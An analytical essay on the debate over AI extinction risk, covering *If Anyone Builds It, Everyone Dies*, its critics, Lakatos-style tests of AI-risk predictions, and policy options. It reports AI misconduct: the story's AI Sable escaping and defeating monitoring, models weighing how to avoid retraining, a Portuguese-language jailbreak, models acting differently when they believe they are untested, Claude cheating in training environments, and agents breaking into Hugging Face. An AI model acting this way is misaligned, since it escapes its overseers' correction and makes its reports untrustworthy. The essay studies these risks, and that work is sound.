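In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The main issue in a dispute over the book was whether people would get a second chance.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and that people rarely solve hard problems without learning from mistakes. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Collier objected that this case depends on fast takeoff, which the book barely mentions. Collier argued that the claim about having one try holds only if superintelligence is so different from today's AI that studying today's AI teaches us nothing, and that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people get more than one try.

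*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher's defense of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that fast takeoff is essential. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until it has already won. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, also allow that thousands of AIs might take over together. To support the claim that humanity gets only one try, the researcher compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth that astronomers have only just noticed. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but if the mission to stop the asteroid fails, there won't be another. A failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI may be informative, but it doesn't give anyone experience with an AI that could succeed.

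Collier, posting as Clara, answered that she had carelessly treated every kind of rapid progress as the same. She still thought the book needed a radical break between the dangerous AI and its predecessors. In its story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours, and it works out how to escape. She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could conquer the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments, so AIs might outperform experts for a long period and still be unable to defeat everyone. What happened during that period would depend on how people responded.

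Another participant pointed out that the book does not present Sable's thoughts as new. It mentions models in 2024 that considered how to avoid retraining, and Sable differs because it can carry out its plan. In one of the book's examples of failed safeguards, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users got around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier thought such failures were a good reason for care. But plenty of safeguards have worked, and she objected that the book calls the safeguards "shallow" and the AI's abilities "deep" without showing that the abilities must overcome the safeguards. A third participant noticed that Sable develops a new way of thinking during the night, which defeats the monitoring, so the story contains a jump after all.

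Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by "a chance". If some AI could take over the world, there has to be a first one, and however fast AI improves, nobody can practise on that one without risking a takeover. But how likely people are to succeed depends on how much the last harmless AI resembles the first dangerous one, and gradual progress should make them more alike. Suppose a safety method that worked on one model has a 60 per cent chance of working on a much stronger model and a 99 per cent chance of working on a slightly stronger one. If AI passes the danger point in one large jump, the probability that people survive is 0.6. If it instead improves through 20 small steps, each of which could be fatal, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Gradual progress helps a lot in this example, even though people have to succeed 20 times.

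There might also be no decisive AI. Many systems could each take over a little more of the economy and government, so that no single release determines what happens. People could then correct each release after seeing how it behaves, but they might still lose control overall, as in Christiano's first story.

Collier says she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects to the claim that it certainly will. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reaches a similar view and finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is lethal. So only the near-certain version of the core claim seems to depend on a sharp break of some kind.

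### New reasons for an old conclusion

Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) describes a conference where people gave at least six different reasons for working on AI safety, including the classic maximiser, Christiano's economic competition, misuse by people, and the bare argument that anything so important deserves attention. Ngo thought this variety was weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. Hanson had noticed the same pattern when people told him they no longer worried much about a sudden takeover but had new worries that were just as serious.

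Ngo also gave a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion. Someone in the 1930s could have worried that nuclear weapons would start a war, go off by accident, cause a bigger explosion than expected or destabilise politics. People who disagreed about which of these mattered could all have been right that the weapons were dangerous.

He suggested three explanations for the shift in AI safety:

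- Newcomers joined because of the original arguments, came to disagree with them and developed others.
- The people who first made the arguments changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the original arguments, or their authors had emphasised some parts too much, so only the emphasis changed.

Ngo thought each was partly true and that none reflected badly on anyone. But he took the first two as slight evidence against the field's importance, since they meant the original arguments were weaker than he had believed. A critic in the discussion replied that some change of this kind is normal in important fields too. Ngo answered that he had found more of it than he expected.

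The first explanation also involves a selection effect. Among people who joined the field because of the original arguments and later rejected them, those who found another reason to worry stayed and the rest left. The field would then appear to keep its conclusion whether or not its arguments held up, even if each member had reasoned honestly.

Collier charges more specifically that Yudkowsky has drawn the same conclusion from two very different technologies. In 2006 he expected programmers to write an AI's values by hand, and he thought those values would warp as the AI improved itself. Now he and Soares argue that an AI will have alien values because companies train neural networks that nobody fully understands. The MIRI researcher replies that Yudkowsky's point was always that nobody knew how to give an AI the right values, by hand or by any other process. That would explain why his conclusion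 stayed the same when the technology changed. But the new technology also gives reasons for hope, since language models learn from human writing and pick up human ideas of right and wrong. Collier's complaint that the book is "selectively permeable to evidence" is fair to the extent that the book uses the worrying facts about neural networks and neglects the reassuring ones.

### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect their central ideas. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains his terms. A research programme has a "hard core" that its members will not give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. A change counts as progress if it leads to new predictions, and as empirical progress if some of them come true. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) quotes his requirement that a better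 theory "predicts some novel, hitherto unexpected fact". He called a change ad hoc if it only saved the theory from a failed prediction.

In the 1840s, for instance, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

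For AI risk, the core claim is the hard core, and the protective belt includes fast takeoff, the singleton and the maximiser. We can ask what each revision predicted.

Collier cites a failed early prediction by Yudkowsky, who expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. It has spent years there. The reply that the argument never needed fast takeoff may be correct, but it yields no new prediction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI company Mechanize, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. This is slightly overstated, because if safeguards are as shallow as Yudkowsky and Soares say, each new generation of AI should tend to break the safeguards that worked on the last one. The evidence so far is mixed, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessors,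 but the later GPT-6.2 cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

Part of their story can also be checked against later events. As Kraus notes, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when the book came out, while its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules about AI. Kraus called this combination implausible. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then OpenAI had cancelled a model for failing its safety tests and California had a law on the most advanced AI. A story is not a forecast, and these precautions may be too weak, but they go further than the story supposed.

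Christiano's predictions held up better. He expected AI to exploit whatever measure people used, and he expected smaller failures before a catastrophe. The exploitation and the smaller failures have both happened, but neither was very surprising, since researchers already knew about a boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points. His claim that influence-seeking AI would learn to look good in tests was bolder. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested, and that a test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested. This fits Christiano's prediction, but a model could also learn to recognize tests without seeking influence.

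Karnofsky predicted that AIs would cause trouble in scattered incidents and that the world would carry on using AI. That describes 2026 well, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but someone who thinks the incidents are harmless would have predicted the same. Salib's essay implies that models should become less human-like as companies train them more on getting correct answers. GPT-6 Astra shows some sign of this, since its written reasoning became less useful to people monitoring it, though better behaviour in other models counts against the prediction.

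The most surprising result supports Amodei's idea that models take on personas. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and became destructive in other ways. When the company instead told it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the researchers, the other destructive behaviour stopped. Nobody who pictured a machine pursuing one fixed goal would have predicted this. Amodei also set a checkable target of training Claude during 2026 so that it almost never violates the spirit of its written principles. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, which is close to the target or well short of it depending on how strictly one reads "almost never".

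So the revisions have produced some new and partly successful predictions, and it would be unfair to call all the revisions evasions. But the successful predictions are about how AI misbehaves, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can accept all of them. They support the core claim only when combined with an argument that such misbehaviour could grow into a catastrophe nobody can stop.

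### Critics who find no good argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examined what they called the standard argument, which combines the premise that AI will become more intelligent than people and escape their control with the premise that an AI of any intelligence could have any goal. They argued that "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises. The first needs general intelligence, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth having. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never surpass people in general intelligence, and a machine with general intelligence might reconsider a terrible goal.

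They tried to repair the argument and failed, but they did not conclude that the risk is zero, because they might have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument. Their objection has two weaknesses. People can think about their goals and still do terrible things, and a narrow skill may be enough to do enormous harm. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and strategy would not need to understand ethics to be dangerous. Amodei's version avoids the objection because it relies on how real models behave, not on which goals are possible in principle.

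The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people decide how much power a system gets and can limit it through monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. They also argue that a company would not put an AI in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, so a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail long before it could destroy the world. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

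This criticism applies to both the restatements and the classic scenario, because it denies that capable AI will be hard to control or that people will hand over control carelessly. It is a good reply to Karnofsky, who assumes that AIs will spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. It works less well for AI inside the companies that build it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment, and no customer had given them any responsibility. The influence-seeking AI that Christiano describes would also do well in less important work in order to get more important work.

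### What a vague claim can justify

Koçak and colleagues reconstruct a blunter criticism from the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls claims about AI destroying humanity unfalsifiable speculation and thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) accepts that such claims are hard to test and attributes this to the subject itself. A theoretical model detailed enough to represent the danger may be too complicated to analyse, and a realistic experiment might require building the powerful AI people worry about. But researchers may be able to divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. People assess the risk of nuclear war similarly, by studying missiles, false alarms and the effects of smoke on the climate without testing the whole.

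A vague warning also makes it hard to choose specific precautions. A town told only that some kind of disaster may strike within ten years can store food and check that its emergency radio works, but it cannot tell whether to build a flood wall or clear the surrounding forest. Amodei partly accepts this. He argues that much stronger government action would need better evidence of concrete danger, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work.

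Some proposals make sense under almost any account of the risk, and others depend on a particular one.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Laws requiring AI companies to publish safety practices and report incidents | Companies notice problems that others would benefit from knowing about |
| Backups and emergency plans for power, water and hospitals | Society can recover from the failures that AI causes |
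| Safety tests before release | Dangerous behaviour appears in tests |
| Rights for AIs to own property and make contracts | AIs have interests of their own and respond to incentives |
| Limits on selling chips to rival countries | The countries in the lead use the extra time to make AI safer |
| A worldwide halt to more advanced AI | Without one, companies would probably build uncontrollable AI before anyone learned to control it, and governments can enforce the halt |

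The first two depend very little on any particular scenario. Amodei supports reporting laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient and oppose policies that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

Salib's essay proposes private-law rights for AI, so that an AI could gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. This might work with a rational competitor, but it would do nothing about an AI that thought it was playing a video game. If Christiano is right about influence-seekers, owning property would make them stronger.

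Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from their particular beliefs about how AI will develop, and that it would wreck the world economy. The MIRI researcher replies that eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so few people own that many, and that everyone could keep using the AI they already have. Even if the ban did that little economic harm, it would delay whatever good more advanced AI could do. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction will accept that delay at once, while someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent might accept it too, but would first want to know how much safer a few more years of work could make AI without a ban.

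Amodei's approach of starting with modest rules and strengthening them as evidence appears also depends on a scenario. It works if clear evidence comes while people can still act on it, which is likely if progress is gradual. If the first unmistakable sign of danger is an AI that nobody can stop, the stronger rules will come too late. Two people could therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and still disagree about how long governments can safely wait.
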